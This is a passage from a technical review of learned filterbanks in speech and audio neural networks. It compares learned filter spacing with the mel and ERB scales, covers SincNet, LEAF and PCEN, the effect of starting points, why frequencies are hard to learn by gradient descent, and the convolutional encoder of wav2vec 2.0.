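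Golik and colleagues, from the same group, then replaced the first layer with a convolutional one, which removes the need for shifted copies. They initialised 64 kernels randomly and trained on 50 hours of English speech. Nearly all became fairly narrow band-pass filters, but three at the top of the range were much wider. About 78% had their centres below 4,000 Hz. They compared the filters' centre frequencies to the mel and Bark scales. The 78% share fits mel spacing, which would put 77% of 64 filters below 4,000 Hz, but it fits ERB spacing (81%) about as well.

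The second convolutional layer in Golik and colleagues' model provides a check on the sorting by centre frequency. Each of its 128 filters has 15 weights in time for every first-layer channel, and the architecture does not specify which channels are neighbours in frequency. When they rearranged these weights by the first layer's centre frequencies, most were close to zero, and the rest formed compact patches. Many patches have positive weights beside negative ones, so the filter responds to energy that starts, stops or moves from one band to another. Other filters smooth the energy in several bands over time. The second layer evidently processes the output of the first as a spectrogram. Its patches also perform some of the functions of the modulation filters in the auditory midbrain.

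In 2015, Hoshen and colleagues at Google trained 40 unconstrained kernels of 25 ms on voice search recordings with simulated noise and echo, drawing the starting weights from a normal distribution. The learned filters were again mostly band-pass, with bandwidths that grew with centre frequency and a spacing "not exactly matching the mel scale". Kernels that started as gammatone filters ended up looking similar, as the next section discusses alongside other controlled starting points. Training used phone labels that a mel-based recogniser had aligned, so transcripts were not the only guide.

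Later that year Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, put a similar first layer in front of a stronger network with recurrent layers and trained it on more than 2,000 hours of speech. It was the first of these waveform systems to match log-mel features on a large vocabulary. In a talk on this work, *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms*, Weiss (2015) counts 20 of the network's 40 filters below 1,000 Hz, compared with about 10 for mel, and calls the learned spacing "somewhat consistent" with the ERB scale. The same researchers also trained networks with filters initialised as gammatones, so this count is good evidence of what training discovers only if these 40 filters began at random.

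Weiss also reports that when the first layer had more filters, more than 80 of them peaked below 1,000 Hz and some were no longer band-pass. Some had wider bands, and others were what he calls harmonic stacks, with several peaks at regular intervals. A voiced sound has its energy at multiples of the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, so a harmonic stack would respond most strongly to a voice at a particular pitch. Mel, Bark and gammatone filterbanks contain no such filters.

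### Spacing below 1,000 Hz

*Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest comparison with the mel curve. The network has 40 or 80 complex filters, each 25 ms long and randomly initialised. A complex filter is a pair of kernels whose squared outputs the network adds together. If the two kernels learn the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, the sum measures the energy near that frequency regardless of phase, so the layer doesn't need extra copies of the filter at other phases. The network was trained to predict letters with a method that works out their timing itself, so its filters, unlike those of Golik and of Hoshen, were learned without another system's alignments.

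They trained separate models on 80 hours of read newspaper text and 1,000 hours of audiobooks, then plotted the filters' centre frequencies, keeping every second filter where there were 80. The curves nearly coincided regardless of corpus or number of filters, and were logarithmic, like the mel scale, but with clearly more filters at low frequencies. Most filters responded mainly near their centre frequencies, with some stray response at high frequencies.

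Speech is loudest at low frequencies, which might attract random kernels there for reasons unrelated to recognition, but this is probably not the main cause in this network. The network's first step starts as pre-emphasis, a standard engineered operation that subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample. By the response formula given earlier, this raises 4,000 Hz by 17 dB relative to 500 Hz. Speech falls by about 15 dB over the same three octaves, using Deloche's estimate of 5 dB per octave, so the complex filters receive a roughly even spectrum, at least when training begins.

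Zeghidour and colleagues conclude that the mel scale is suboptimal for speech recognition and that a learnable front end finds a better one. Their models agree with each other and with the Google filters, which suggests that the crowding of filters at low frequencies is not due to chance. But a curve shows only the spacing at the end of training, and accuracy comparisons are needed to test whether that spacing improves recognition. Some of the agreement may also come from steps that all these networks share.

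Filters learned from a Fourier spectrum looked different. In *Acoustic Modeling from Frequency-Domain Representations of Speech*, Ghahremani, Hadian and colleagues had the network compute the spectrum of each 10 ms segment of telephone speech and learn only the weights that pool it into bands, as the mel triangles do. They limited each weight to between 0 and 1 but imposed no shape, and do not report the starting values. Each learned filter had a single peak, shaped like the top of a cosine wave, and was wider than a mel filter. The width at a given frequency stayed about the same with 40, 100 or 200 filters, so larger sets overlapped more, whereas mel triangles would have become narrower.

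Ghahremani and colleagues also fitted a formula to the learned centres. For filter i of M, with x = 4000 · i/M, the centre is at

f = 1.6·10⁻¹¹ x⁴ − 7.4·10⁻⁸ x³ + 2.2·10⁻⁴ x² + 0.23 x

At x = 2,000, the middle of the bank, this gives about 1,000 Hz. The midpoint is about 1,110 Hz for mel and 750 Hz for ERB, so these filters are closer to mel. The table lists this result with the earlier counts. The last three columns come from placing the same number of filters at equal steps along each scale.

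| Learned filters | Counted below | Learned | Linear | Mel | ERB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golik and colleagues, 64 filters | 4,000 Hz | 50 | 32 | 49 | 52 |
| Weiss, 40 filters | 1,000 Hz | 20 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Weiss, 128 filters | 1,000 Hz | over 80 | 16 | 45 | 60 |
| Ghahremani and colleagues, 100 filters, speech up to 4,000 Hz | 1,000 Hz | about 50 | 25 | 47 | 58 |

None of the learned filter sets is close to linearly spaced, but they do not agree on a scale. Google's 40 filters match ERB and its 128 are more crowded at low frequencies than any of the scales would place them, while the filters learned from a spectrum are nearly mel. A likely reason is that a power spectrum has no phase. Models that learn from the waveform can use extra filters for shifted copies or for pitch, which makes the spacing look closer in the sorted plot. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zeghidour's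 complex filters have little need for copies and are still crowded at low frequencies.

### Filters the recogniser ignores

Most sets of learned filters include some with no clear frequency band. In Tüske and colleagues' network, about a quarter of the units were like this. Ghahremani and colleagues consider it one of the main problems of learning from the waveform, and their own system penalises the Fourier transform of the kernels to narrow their frequency bands. A plot of learned filters may therefore look tidy partly because of such a penalty.

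In a 2023 comparison, Vieting and colleagues tested whether the untidy filters matter. They examined 150 kernels of 10 ms that they had trained from scratch on 960 hours of audiobooks. When sorted and plotted, the kernels resembled a gammatone filterbank, with nonlinear spacing and bands that widened with frequency. However, they suppressed frequencies outside their bands less well than gammatones do, and several had no recognisable band. The comparison also included the first layer of wav2vec 2.0, which looks less like an auditory filterbank and is discussed in a later section.

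They then ranked the kernels by peak-to-average ratio, the largest value of the frequency response divided by its mean. A narrow band-pass filter has a high ratio, and a filter that passes everything has a ratio near 1. They set some of the kernels to zero and ran the recogniser without retraining it. Removing the 20 least selective kernels changed the word error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The rate rose clearly, from 7.0% to 7.7%, only after they removed 50, a third of the total. Removing just the five most selective kernels noticeably worsened recognition.

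The network evidently relies on its band-pass filters and makes little use of the least selective ones. The test shows less clearly whether sharpness itself matters. Low-frequency filters tend to have the narrowest bands in hertz, and so the highest ratios, and the five sharpest may have been the only ones covering an important part of the spectrum. Removing five broader filters from the middle of the range might have done as much damage. The result also comes from a single trained network, which had no chance to adapt after the filters were removed.

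Vieting and colleagues attribute the unused filters to imperfect training. In a 2025 study, the group trained the same type of front end for 100 passes through the data instead of 20, and fewer filters appeared to be unused, which fits this explanation.

### What the architecture supplies

When filters start from random values, the designer no longer chooses them but still chooses the architecture around them. Hoshen and colleagues say they built their network "to mimic the steps involved in computing mel-fb [mel filterbank] features". The network uses 40 channels, 25 ms kernels and a 10 ms step, followed by rectification, pooling and a logarithm, all of which have counterparts in the log-mel calculation. Weiss ends his talk by describing the field's move from feature engineering to "deep net architecture engineering".

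Zeghidour's network retains just as much. Its kernels are 25 ms long, and a fixed bell-shaped window of the same length smooths the energy of their outputs over time, moving in steps of 10 ms. The network then takes the logarithm and normalises each channel. The filters can influence the rest of the system only through this smoothed, compressed energy, so band-pass filters are an obvious result of training.

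In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) argue that learned front ends generally inherit their design from hand-crafted features. They include their own group's earlier front end, whose two layers imitate the two stages of gammatone features. They also note that logarithms and roots, which imitate how perceived loudness grows with intensity, are uncommon in neural networks for other purposes. To test whether the filters depend on this inheritance, they built a more generic network. Its first layer has 128 randomly initialised kernels of 256 samples. The next six layers are identical and use small 3 × 3 kernels, like those in image recognition networks, which slide over both time and the channels of the first layer. The network has no logarithm, root or separate smoothing stage.

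The first layer still learned band-pass filters similar to a gammatone filterbank. This is the best evidence so far that the shape of the filters does not depend on an architecture copied from the engineered pipeline. Some engineering remains, since the 16 ms kernel is a typical window length for speech and the training labels are phonemes from a pronouncing dictionary. Vieting and colleagues also blank out random stretches of time and frequency in the input during training. This could favour band-pass filters too, because a network that keeps losing whole frequency bands may well benefit from channels that each depend on only a few frequencies.

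Vieting and colleagues also plotted the filters in the order in which the network holds them. In the two older architectures they compared, the order looked random. In the new network, neighbouring channels formed runs with steadily rising or falling centre frequencies. They attribute this to the 3 × 3 kernels, which cover only three adjacent channels at a time and so can combine related frequencies only if they are next to each other. The network had no built-in frequency axis, so these runs came from training. The difference between the architectures is not visible in the sorted plots.

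The same study varied the size of the first layer. Shortening the kernels from 256 samples made little difference until they reached 16 samples (1 ms), when the network failed to learn. Reducing the number of channels lowered accuracy only slightly, even with only eight. Vieting and colleagues point out that 1987 guidance for gammatone filterbanks gives minimums of 32 samples and eight channels. Eight filters cannot match the fine spacing of any perceptual scale below 1,000 Hz, so the later layers must recover much of the detail. The exact spacing of the first layer's filters is probably not critical for recognition, which would help explain why different systems end up with different curves.

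### Other tasks and other filters

The filters that a network learns seem to depend on its task, not only on the physics of sound. In *Audio Transformers*, Verma and Berger (2021) trained a network to label everyday sounds from 200 categories. They cut one-second clips into 25 ms pieces and passed each piece through a layer of 2,048 units. They compared the sorted filters with those that the same front end had learned when trained to identify the pitches in music with several notes at once. Both sets were nonlinear, with bandwidths that varied across the range, but their shape and resolution differed. The plot for everyday sounds also rose in steps, because groups of filters had the same frequency but different phases. Some filters were not tuned to a frequency and instead resembled detectors for the onset of a sound or for slow changes in loudness.

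This fits the prediction from efficient coding that different sounds call for different filters. However, Verma and Berger's comparison changes both the task and the recordings, so it does not separate their effects. They also compare the filterbanks by eye, without measuring how much they differ.

Speech separation contrasts more strongly with recognition. Conv-TasNet, a network that separates the voices of people talking at once, has to reconstruct each speaker's waveform, so it cannot discard phase. Its best version has 512 learned kernels of 16 samples at 8,000 samples per second, which is 2 ms, far shorter than the kernels of most recognisers. More than 60% of them peak below 1,000 Hz, in a range that ends at 4,000 Hz, compared with about 47% under mel spacing and 58% under ERB spacing. The resemblance to an auditory filterbank is mostly superficial, because a 2 ms kernel cannot separate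 tones less than about 500 Hz apart. About 300 kernels therefore cover a region with room for only two or three distinct bands. Many of them repeat the same low frequency at different phases, which helps to rebuild a waveform but does little to distinguish vowels.

Short learned kernels are not always the best choice, even for separation. *Universal Sound Separation* (2019) extended the task from speech to sounds of all types and compared learned kernels with a fixed Fourier transform over a range of window lengths. The best results came from the fixed transform combined with the type of network that Conv-TasNet uses. The best window length depended on the network, the transform and the data.

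Recognisers that receive sound from more than one microphone also learn to use the difference in arrival time between microphones, which log-mel features discard along with the phase. In one of Hoshen and colleagues' experiments, two microphones were 14 cm apart, so a sound from the side reached one less than a millisecond before the other. Each learned filter had one kernel per microphone, and the two kernels were usually similar band-pass shapes with a small delay between them. Adding their outputs cancels sound from a particular direction. Several filters had the same frequency band but different delays, so each suppresses noise from a different direction, even though they would look like duplicates on a sorted plot.

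The training data affect how far the filters specialise in this way. In the larger network that Weiss describes, about 80% of the filters responded differently to different directions when the microphones were always the same distance apart. When the distance varied between recordings, only 30% of the filters cancelled sound from a particular direction, and several responded mainly to one microphone. They were still band-pass.

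## Controlled starting points: do filters move from where they begin?

Many learned front ends start from mel spacing instead of random values. If their filters are still close to mel after training, either training found nothing better or it failed to move them. Starting the same network from several different spacings helps separate these explanations. If training works and one spacing is best, the filters should end up in about the same place wherever they began.

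### Three designs that start from mel

SincNet, which Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018), forces every first-layer kernel to be a band-pass filter. An ideal band-pass filter passes everything between a lower cutoff f₁ and an upper cutoff f₂ and blocks the rest. Its kernel is the difference between two low-pass filters:

g[n] = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

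Training adjusts only the cutoffs, which are fractions of the sampling rate. With 80 filters of 251 samples, an ordinary convolutional layer learns 20,080 weights, while a SincNet layer learns 160 cutoffs. A perfectly sharp filter would need an infinitely long kernel, so SincNet cuts the kernel short and fades out its ends. The cutoffs can start at random or mel values, and *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) used mel values.

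Time-domain filterbanks, from Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition*, use a formula only for the starting point. Each filter begins as a Gabor filter, which is a wave inside a bell-shaped envelope:

φₙ(t) ∝ e^(2πiηₙt) · e^(−t²/2σₙ²)

Here ηₙ is the centre frequency and σₙ sets the duration, so a larger σₙ gives a narrower band. The filter is complex, so the network adds the squared outputs of two kernels and smooths the sum with a fixed window h:

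Y[n, t] ≈ (|x ∗ φₙ|² ∗ h²)(t)

where ∗ stands for convolution. If ηₙ and σₙ match the centre and width of the n-th mel triangle, Y is very close to an ordinary mel band energy. Training can then change all 400 weights of each of the 80 kernels, so nothing keeps them in the Gabor shape.

LEAF, short for "learnable audio frontend", keeps the Gabor formula throughout. In the design of Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, training can change only the centre frequency and width of each filter. The smoothing window is a bell curve whose width is also learned, separately for each channel. LEAF replaces the logarithm with per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which compares the energy E in a channel with its own recent average M:

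M[t] = (1 − s) · M[t−1] + s · E[t]

PCEN[t] = (E[t] / (ε + M[t])^α + δ)^r − δ^r

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The smoothing coefficient s starts at 0.04, so with one step every 10 ms the average covers roughly the last quarter of a second. Dividing by M^α removes most of a channel's steady level. With the starting value α = 0.96, a recording with 100 times the energy gives a ratio only about 20% larger. The offset δ and the exponent r, which starts at 0.5, then compress what remains. Each channel has seven learned numbers (two for the filter, one for smoothing and four for PCEN), so a bank of 40 has 280.

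### Training from a mel start

SincNet is the clearest case of filters that move. Ravanelli and Bengio added noise to TIMIT between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz, which made that band almost useless, and then summed the frequency responses of all the filters. After one hour of training speech, the sum already had a dip in the noisy band. An ordinary convolutional network developed the same dip later. SincNet's first layer does not learn a gain for each filter, so the dip must come from cutoffs that moved. They did not have to move far, because only five or six of the 80 mel-spaced filters are centred in that band, and each of those is within 250 Hz of the nearest edge.

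When Zeghidour and colleagues trained time-domain filterbanks on TIMIT, the centre frequencies mostly kept their mel spacing, but the bandwidths became much more varied. Some filters, which had started as symmetrical Gabor filters, also developed a sharp attack and a slow decay, like gammatone filters. The learned filterbank reached a phone error rate of 20.3%, compared with 21.8% when the filters stayed frozen and 20.6% for ordinary mel features.

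A network that started from random weights had an error rate of 31.7%, probably because its smoothing window was random too. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues, 2018) compared random and mel starts again, on read newspaper text and with a standard smoothing window. The word error rate was 5.7% with filters that began at random, 6.1% with filters that began at mel, and 6.6% with ordinary mel features. The researchers attribute the change to the window. The corpus and normalisation also differed from the earlier study, so the comparison does not completely isolate the window's effect, but it does show that free kernels can do without a mel start.

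In LEAF the filters barely moved. After training on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled everyday sounds, the centre frequencies stayed near mel except at the ends of the range, where the lowest filter sat at about 60 Hz instead of 100 Hz. The filters also tended to keep their original order, although nothing in the design forces them to. Zeghidour and colleagues conclude that mel is a strong starting point. When they trained unconstrained kernels from the same mel start, the responses became spiky and spread widely over the frequency range. Zeghidour and colleagues introduced the Gabor constraint partly to prevent this.

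Most of LEAF's advantage comes from the normalisation. Averaged over eight sound classification tasks, log-mel features reached 73.9% accuracy, and swapping in only LEAF's learned filters and smoothing raised this to 74.6%. Mel filters with PCEN normalisation reached 76.4%, and the complete LEAF reached 76.9%.

Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2023), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, trained LEAF to spot keywords, recognise emotions and identify languages, and compared each component's parameters before and after training. The centre frequencies, bandwidths and smoothing windows did not change appreciably on any of the three tasks, but the PCEN layer did. Training the front end also made little difference to accuracy, which on keywords was 94.8% with all of LEAF frozen and 95.2% with all of it trained.

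On language identification, Meng and colleagues got 95.1% by training only the filters and smoothing windows, compared with 91.7% for a frozen front end and 91.0% for a fully trained one. They plot only the fully trained model's filters, so it is not clear what changed in the better model. They suggest that the starting filters may already be optimal, but their experiments cannot test this because all of them started from mel.

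### Four starting points on two tasks

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, trained LEAF from four starting points, with the centre frequencies of its 40 filters evenly spaced in mel, Bark or hertz, or drawn at random and sorted. One task was voice activity detection (deciding when someone is speaking) on TIMIT sentences with added noise, and the other was identifying 397 bird species from recordings. Birds sing mostly between about 800 and 8,000 Hz, while most of the energy in speech lies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, so a front end that adapts should learn different filters for the two tasks.

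To measure movement they treated each filter's frequency response as a probability distribution. P is the response before training, Q the response after it, and M their average. The Jensen–Shannon distance is

D(P, Q) = √( ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M) ), where KL(A‖B) = Σₓ A(x) · log₂(A(x)/B(x))

The distance D is 0 if the filter has not changed and 1 if the old and new responses do not overlap at all. LEAF's responses are bell curves, and when a bell curve shifts without changing width, D is approximately the shift divided by the curve's width at half its height. A distance of 0.1 therefore means that the filter has moved by about a tenth of its width.

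The table gives the mean distance for each starting point. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Starting spacing | Voice: distance moved | Voice: F1 frozen | Voice: F1 trained | Birds: distance moved | Birds: F1 frozen | Birds: F1 trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 0.663 | 0.674 |
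| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 0.660 | 0.668 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 0.653 | 0.662 |

On voice detection the filters hardly moved, whether they began at linear, mel or Bark spacing. Forty linearly spaced filters are each about 195 Hz wide, so a distance of 0.07 is a shift of around 14 Hz. The 20th filter starts at about 3,900 Hz and would have to drop by 2,200 Hz to reach its place on the mel scale.

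The bird filters moved further, but usually by less than half their width, and the banks still looked much as they had at the start. The exception was the random bank, which moved towards even spacing. This was a small change, because 40 random frequencies, sorted and plotted, already lie close to a straight line.

Linear spacing scored best on both tasks, though Anderson and colleagues had expected it to do poorly on both. Its lead over mel on voice detection was only 0.004, and each starting point had a single training run, so the ranking of the top three means little. The more important result is that quite different spacings did almost equally well. Ordinary log-mel features beat all four frozen banks on voice detection (F1 0.847) but did worse than all of them on birds (0.646).

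On voice detection, the random start scored 0.807, about 0.05 below the other starts, yet its filters moved by only about a quarter of their width. Spacing therefore affected performance on this task, and training did not reach a better arrangement that existed. Anderson and colleagues take this as a failure of optimisation, not as a sign that the starting filters were already good. The evidence is one random draw, and they do not identify the cause.

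### Why frequencies are hard to learn

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, explain why this fails even in the simple task of matching the frequency of a single tone. Suppose that the target tone has frequency f*, the model produces a tone of the same strength at frequency f, and their phases agree in the middle of a window of N samples. The squared difference between them, summed over the window, is approximately

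L(f) ≈ N · [1 − sin(x)/x], where x = πN(f − f*)/16000

The error L is zero at the right frequency. For a window of 400 samples, the valley around it extends only 57 Hz to each side. Beyond that the error ripples, with a small dip about every 80 Hz, and a model that starts 500 Hz away settles in the nearest dip. A longer window makes this worse, because the valley narrows and the ripples flatten. With 4,096 samples, the valley extends less than 6 Hz to each side, and outside it the gradient contains almost no information about where the target is.

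Hayes and colleagues solve the problem by replacing the tone with the real part of zⁿ, where z is a complex number. The angle of z sets the frequency, and if the size of z is below 1, the tone fades over time. A tone that fades quickly spreads over many frequencies, so the error responds to a target at a distant frequency. The optimiser can shrink z, turn it and then let it grow back at the correct angle. On mixtures of 2, 8 or 32 tones, ordinary gradient descent made little or no progress. This method made clear progress, although with more tones several of them sometimes settled on the same target.

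The difficulty is well known in audio work. *SLASH* (2025), a method for estimating the pitch of a voice, computes a spectrogram directly from the pitch because fitting pitch through the waveform runs into many local minima. *Band-Count Dense Modal Estimation with Fixed-Frequency Differentiable Resonator Refinement* (2026) describes a system that models resonating objects with frequencies chosen in advance, using gradient descent only to fit how loud each resonance is and how fast it dies away.

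Filterbanks such as LEAF do not try to reproduce a tone, so the argument does not carry over exactly. They measure energy, which has no ripples, but their gradients are just as local. For a bell-shaped filter of width b and a sound with power spectrum S(f), the energy and its derivative are

E(η) = ∫ S(f) · e^(−(f−η)²/2b²) df

dE/dη = (1/b²) · ∫ (f − η) · S(f) · e^(−(f−η)²/2b²) df

The exponential is close to zero more than about 3b from the filter's centre, so the gradient depends almost entirely on sound within that range. For a mel filter at 1,000 Hz in a bank of 40, the range is about 130 Hz on either side, and a useful band 1,000 Hz away has almost no effect. This would explain why SincNet's filters could move out of a noisy band a few hundred hertz wide, while Anderson's linear bank never moved towards mel.

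The step size probably did not limit how far the filters moved. Zeghidour and colleagues trained LEAF for a million steps with Adam, which rescales gradients so that a consistent one moves a parameter by about the learning rate at each step. Their learning rate was 0.0001 and they stored centre frequencies as fractions of the sampling rate, so each step could move a filter by about 1.6 Hz. A filter could cover 2,200 Hz in under 1,400 steps if its gradient kept pointing the same way, which evidently did not happen.

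Later layers may also keep the filters from moving. They adapt to the output of each channel, so moving a filter disrupts them before it helps. Nobody has tested this directly on LEAF. The local minima for tones are well established, but their role in filterbanks is still a conjecture.

### Why free kernels can reach a new spacing

The inspection studies found that free kernels that start at random end up with nonlinear spacing. Hoshen and colleagues also got similar-looking filters from random and gammatone starts, whereas Anderson and colleagues looked for such agreement in LEAF and did not find it. These results are consistent with speech itself pulling filters towards an auditory scale and LEAF's filters merely getting stuck near their starting points, but they don't establish either explanation.

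Lostanlen, Haider and colleagues (2023), in *Fitting Auditory Filterbanks with Multiresolution Neural Networks*, provide the most direct comparison. They removed the recognition task and trained one layer of filters to copy the output of an existing filterbank, so the right answer was known. For speech, the target was a gammatone bank on the ERB scale and the recordings were English vowels. Free kernels started from random weights, while LEAF's Gabor filters started from mel, which is much closer to the target. The free kernels reached an error of 2.1, compared with 10.1 for the Gabor filters, which barely improved during training.

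Part of this gap is due to shape, because a symmetrical Gabor filter cannot copy the sharp attack of a gammatone. Shape is probably not the main reason, though. When the targets were sine waves with symmetrical envelopes, which a Gabor filter can match closely, the Gabor filters still had about twice the error of the free kernels (22.3 against 11.5). The free kernels found the right frequencies but picked up noise outside their bands. The third model, which splits the sound into octaves before applying free kernels, had the lowest error on all the targets.

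The likely explanation is that a free kernel can change its peak frequency without sliding through the frequencies in between. Its response at each frequency is a weighted sum of its weights, and a random kernel responds a little at all frequencies, so training can strengthen the response at a useful frequency while the old peak fades. A Gabor filter has no response outside its band to strengthen. Hayes and colleagues' fading tone works similarly, because the extra parameter opens a path around the barrier. Lostanlen and colleagues show the difference in outcome but did not follow individual kernels during training, so this mechanism is also conjecture.

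Free kernels also depend partly on their starting point. Those that began at mel in the 2017 study mostly kept mel spacing, while those that began at random in the later convolutional network of Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues were more crowded at low frequencies than mel filters. The two networks used different recordings and different later layers, so the starting point may not be the only cause. If it is the only cause, training for speech recognition does not move filters strongly towards any one spacing. Anderson's three nearly equal scores suggest the same, as do Deloche's finding that very different bandwidths encode speech almost equally well and Vieting and colleagues' recogniser that worked with only eight channels.

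### Newer designs

*ISAC* (2025) presents an invertible filterbank for neural networks and notes that earlier work found perceptual starting points such as mel helpful. Maciejko's *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet* (2026) builds a fake-speech detector on LEAF's design, in which the Gabor filters start as an approximate mel filterbank.

*Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-End for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (Meng, Sethu and colleagues, 2025) freezes LEAF's filters at mel and concentrates on PCEN, citing Anderson and the group's own earlier study as reasons. Learning PCEN did not always help. On speaker identification, accuracy fell from 41.3% with PCEN frozen to 35.5% with learned values, but rose to 49.8% when a small network adjusted two PCEN parameters continuously as the sound changed. The main limitation on that task seems to be that the settings, learned or not, stay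 constant as the sound changes.

Sensitivity to starting values also appears outside filterbanks that resemble LEAF. *FiTS* (2026) describes networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by pulses. The neurons have preferred frequencies between 1 and 50 Hz, which are rates of change over time rather than audio frequencies. Logarithmic spacing gave the highest mean accuracy whether the frequencies were frozen or learned, and learning did not remove the effect of the starting values. From a linear start, learning lowered the mean accuracy from 91.7% to 91.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

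### Are parametric filters more interpretable?

People often argue for SincNet and LEAF because their filters are easy to understand. Ravanelli and Bengio call SincNet's first layer more interpretable than other approaches because each parameter has a clear physical meaning, and Zeghidour and colleagues make a similar case for Gabor filters. The parameters are easy to read, since two numbers in hertz describe a sinc filter completely. A filter stored as 251 weights needs a Fourier transform to show which frequencies it passes, and its frequency response may have several peaks.

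But sinc filters are easy to read because their formula makes every one band-pass, whether before training, after training or in a network trained on random labels. A plot of tidy bands therefore cannot support the claim that networks relearn band-pass filters. Only free kernels can test that claim. The constraint may also exclude useful filters. For example, SincNet and LEAF cannot produce the harmonic stacks that Weiss saw in free kernels. *Frequency Selective Neural Networks as a Foundation Architecture for Time Series Learning* (2026) also criticises both designs because their filter shapes are too rigid.

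The positions of the bands could still be informative if they differ from the starting positions. Ravanelli and Bengio summed the responses of filters trained to identify speakers and found three peaks. One was in the range of voice pitch, one was near 500 Hz, the average position of the vocal tract's lowest resonance, and one was between 900 and 1,400 Hz, which covers part of the range of the second resonance. All three are plausible cues to a speaker's identity. Their plot compares SincNet with an ordinary network but not with SincNet before training, so it does not show how much of the pattern came from training.

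Recent papers often infer what filters learned from their final state alone. *SincQDR-VAD* (2025), on voice detection, presents the varied cutoffs of 64 learned sinc filters as evidence that the filters focus on the frequencies most relevant to speech. But mel filters also have varied cutoffs, and Anderson's results on the same task, although with Gabor filters, suggest that the starting point may account for much of the pattern.

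Chowdhury, Samui and Saha (2026), in *SincDPNet*, trained a small network to recognise bathroom sounds such as taps, showers and doors. Its learned sinc filters are dense at low and middle frequencies and sparse at high ones, which they relate to the energy of running water. A mel-spaced bank has the same general pattern. A version with a fixed sinc bank had an F1 score averaged over classes of 0.644, compared with 0.651 for the learned bank. Scores varied by about 0.05 between runs, so the experiment found no clear benefit from learning the bands. An unconstrained convolution scored 0.615, which suggests that any advantage of the sinc filters came from their band-pass shape, though that gap is also within the variation.

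Parametric filters make movement easy to measure, so Anderson and colleagues could reduce each filter's change to one number. They reveal much less about what a network uses. In SincNet, the later layers determine how much each filter matters, so a filter can have clear cutoffs and still contribute nothing to the output. Finding out which bands matter requires removing filters and measuring how much performance drops, as Vieting and colleagues did with free kernels.

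## Test signals and correlations: what the feature encoder of wav2vec 2.0 computes

The free kernels that came to resemble an auditory filterbank were mostly 10 to 25 ms long. The first kernels of wav2vec 2.0 last less than 1 ms, and six more convolutional layers follow before the Transformer. HuBERT and WavLM, two later self-supervised models that predict cluster labels for hidden stretches of speech, use the same encoder design. The common summary that this encoder learns something like a mel filterbank is wrong for its first layer and only partly right for its output.

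### From 10 samples to 400

Baevski and colleagues gave every layer 512 channels. The kernels cover 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 positions. The strides, which are the distances a kernel moves between one output and the next, are 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Only the first layer slides over the sound wave itself. A second-layer kernel covers three first-layer outputs, each of which covers 10 samples and starts 5 samples after the one before, so it covers 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 samples. In general, a layer with kernel length kₗ and stride sₗ has a window of Rₗ samples and a step of Jₗ samples, where

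Rₗ = Rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) · Jₗ₋₁ and Jₗ = sₗ · Jₗ₋₁

and R₀ = J₀ = 1. The last column of the table is 16,000 divided by the window.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Window (samples) | Step (samples) | Finest frequency separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1,600 Hz |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 800 Hz |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 400 Hz |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 200 Hz |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 160 | 80 | 100 Hz |
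| 6 | 2 | 2 | 240 | 160 | 67 Hz |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 400 | 320 | 40 Hz |

Each output vector covers 400 samples, or 25 ms, the same as the standard window for log-mel features. The window moves 320 samples, or 20 ms, at a time, twice the usual step, so neighbouring windows share only 5 ms of sound. The encoder outputs 49 vectors of 512 numbers for each second of speech. That is about 25,000 numbers, more than the 16,000 input samples and three times as many as 80 log-mel bands produce. The encoder therefore has room to keep a good deal of information that a mel filterbank discards.

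The 40 Hz in the last row is a best case. *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (Cosme-Clifford, 2026) measured the final layers of three models that compress or generate audio with similar stacks of strided convolutions. Their narrowest filters were 10 to 35 times as wide as the limit set by the window. That ratio may not carry over to wav2vec 2.0, because those models have windows much longer than 25 ms, but it shows that a stack of short kernels does not guarantee the resolution its whole window would allow.

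### The first layer

Each first-layer kernel in wav2vec 2.0 has only ten weights. Like the equally short kernels of Palaz and colleagues, these kernels cannot separate tones less than about 1,600 Hz apart, so training cannot turn this layer into a mel filterbank. A kernel's strength and phase at 0, 1,600, 3,200, 4,800, 6,400 and 8,000 Hz determine its response at every frequency in between. Because each kernel has ten weights, at most ten of the 512 kernels can be linearly independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those ten. The extra kernels may still be useful, because the nonlinearity that follows acts on each kernel's output separately, but the layer cannot represent 512 different frequency bands.

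According to *ISAC*, researchers usually choose such short kernels because they need less computation and have done better in experiments, and because long kernels can be numerically unstable or overfit small datasets.

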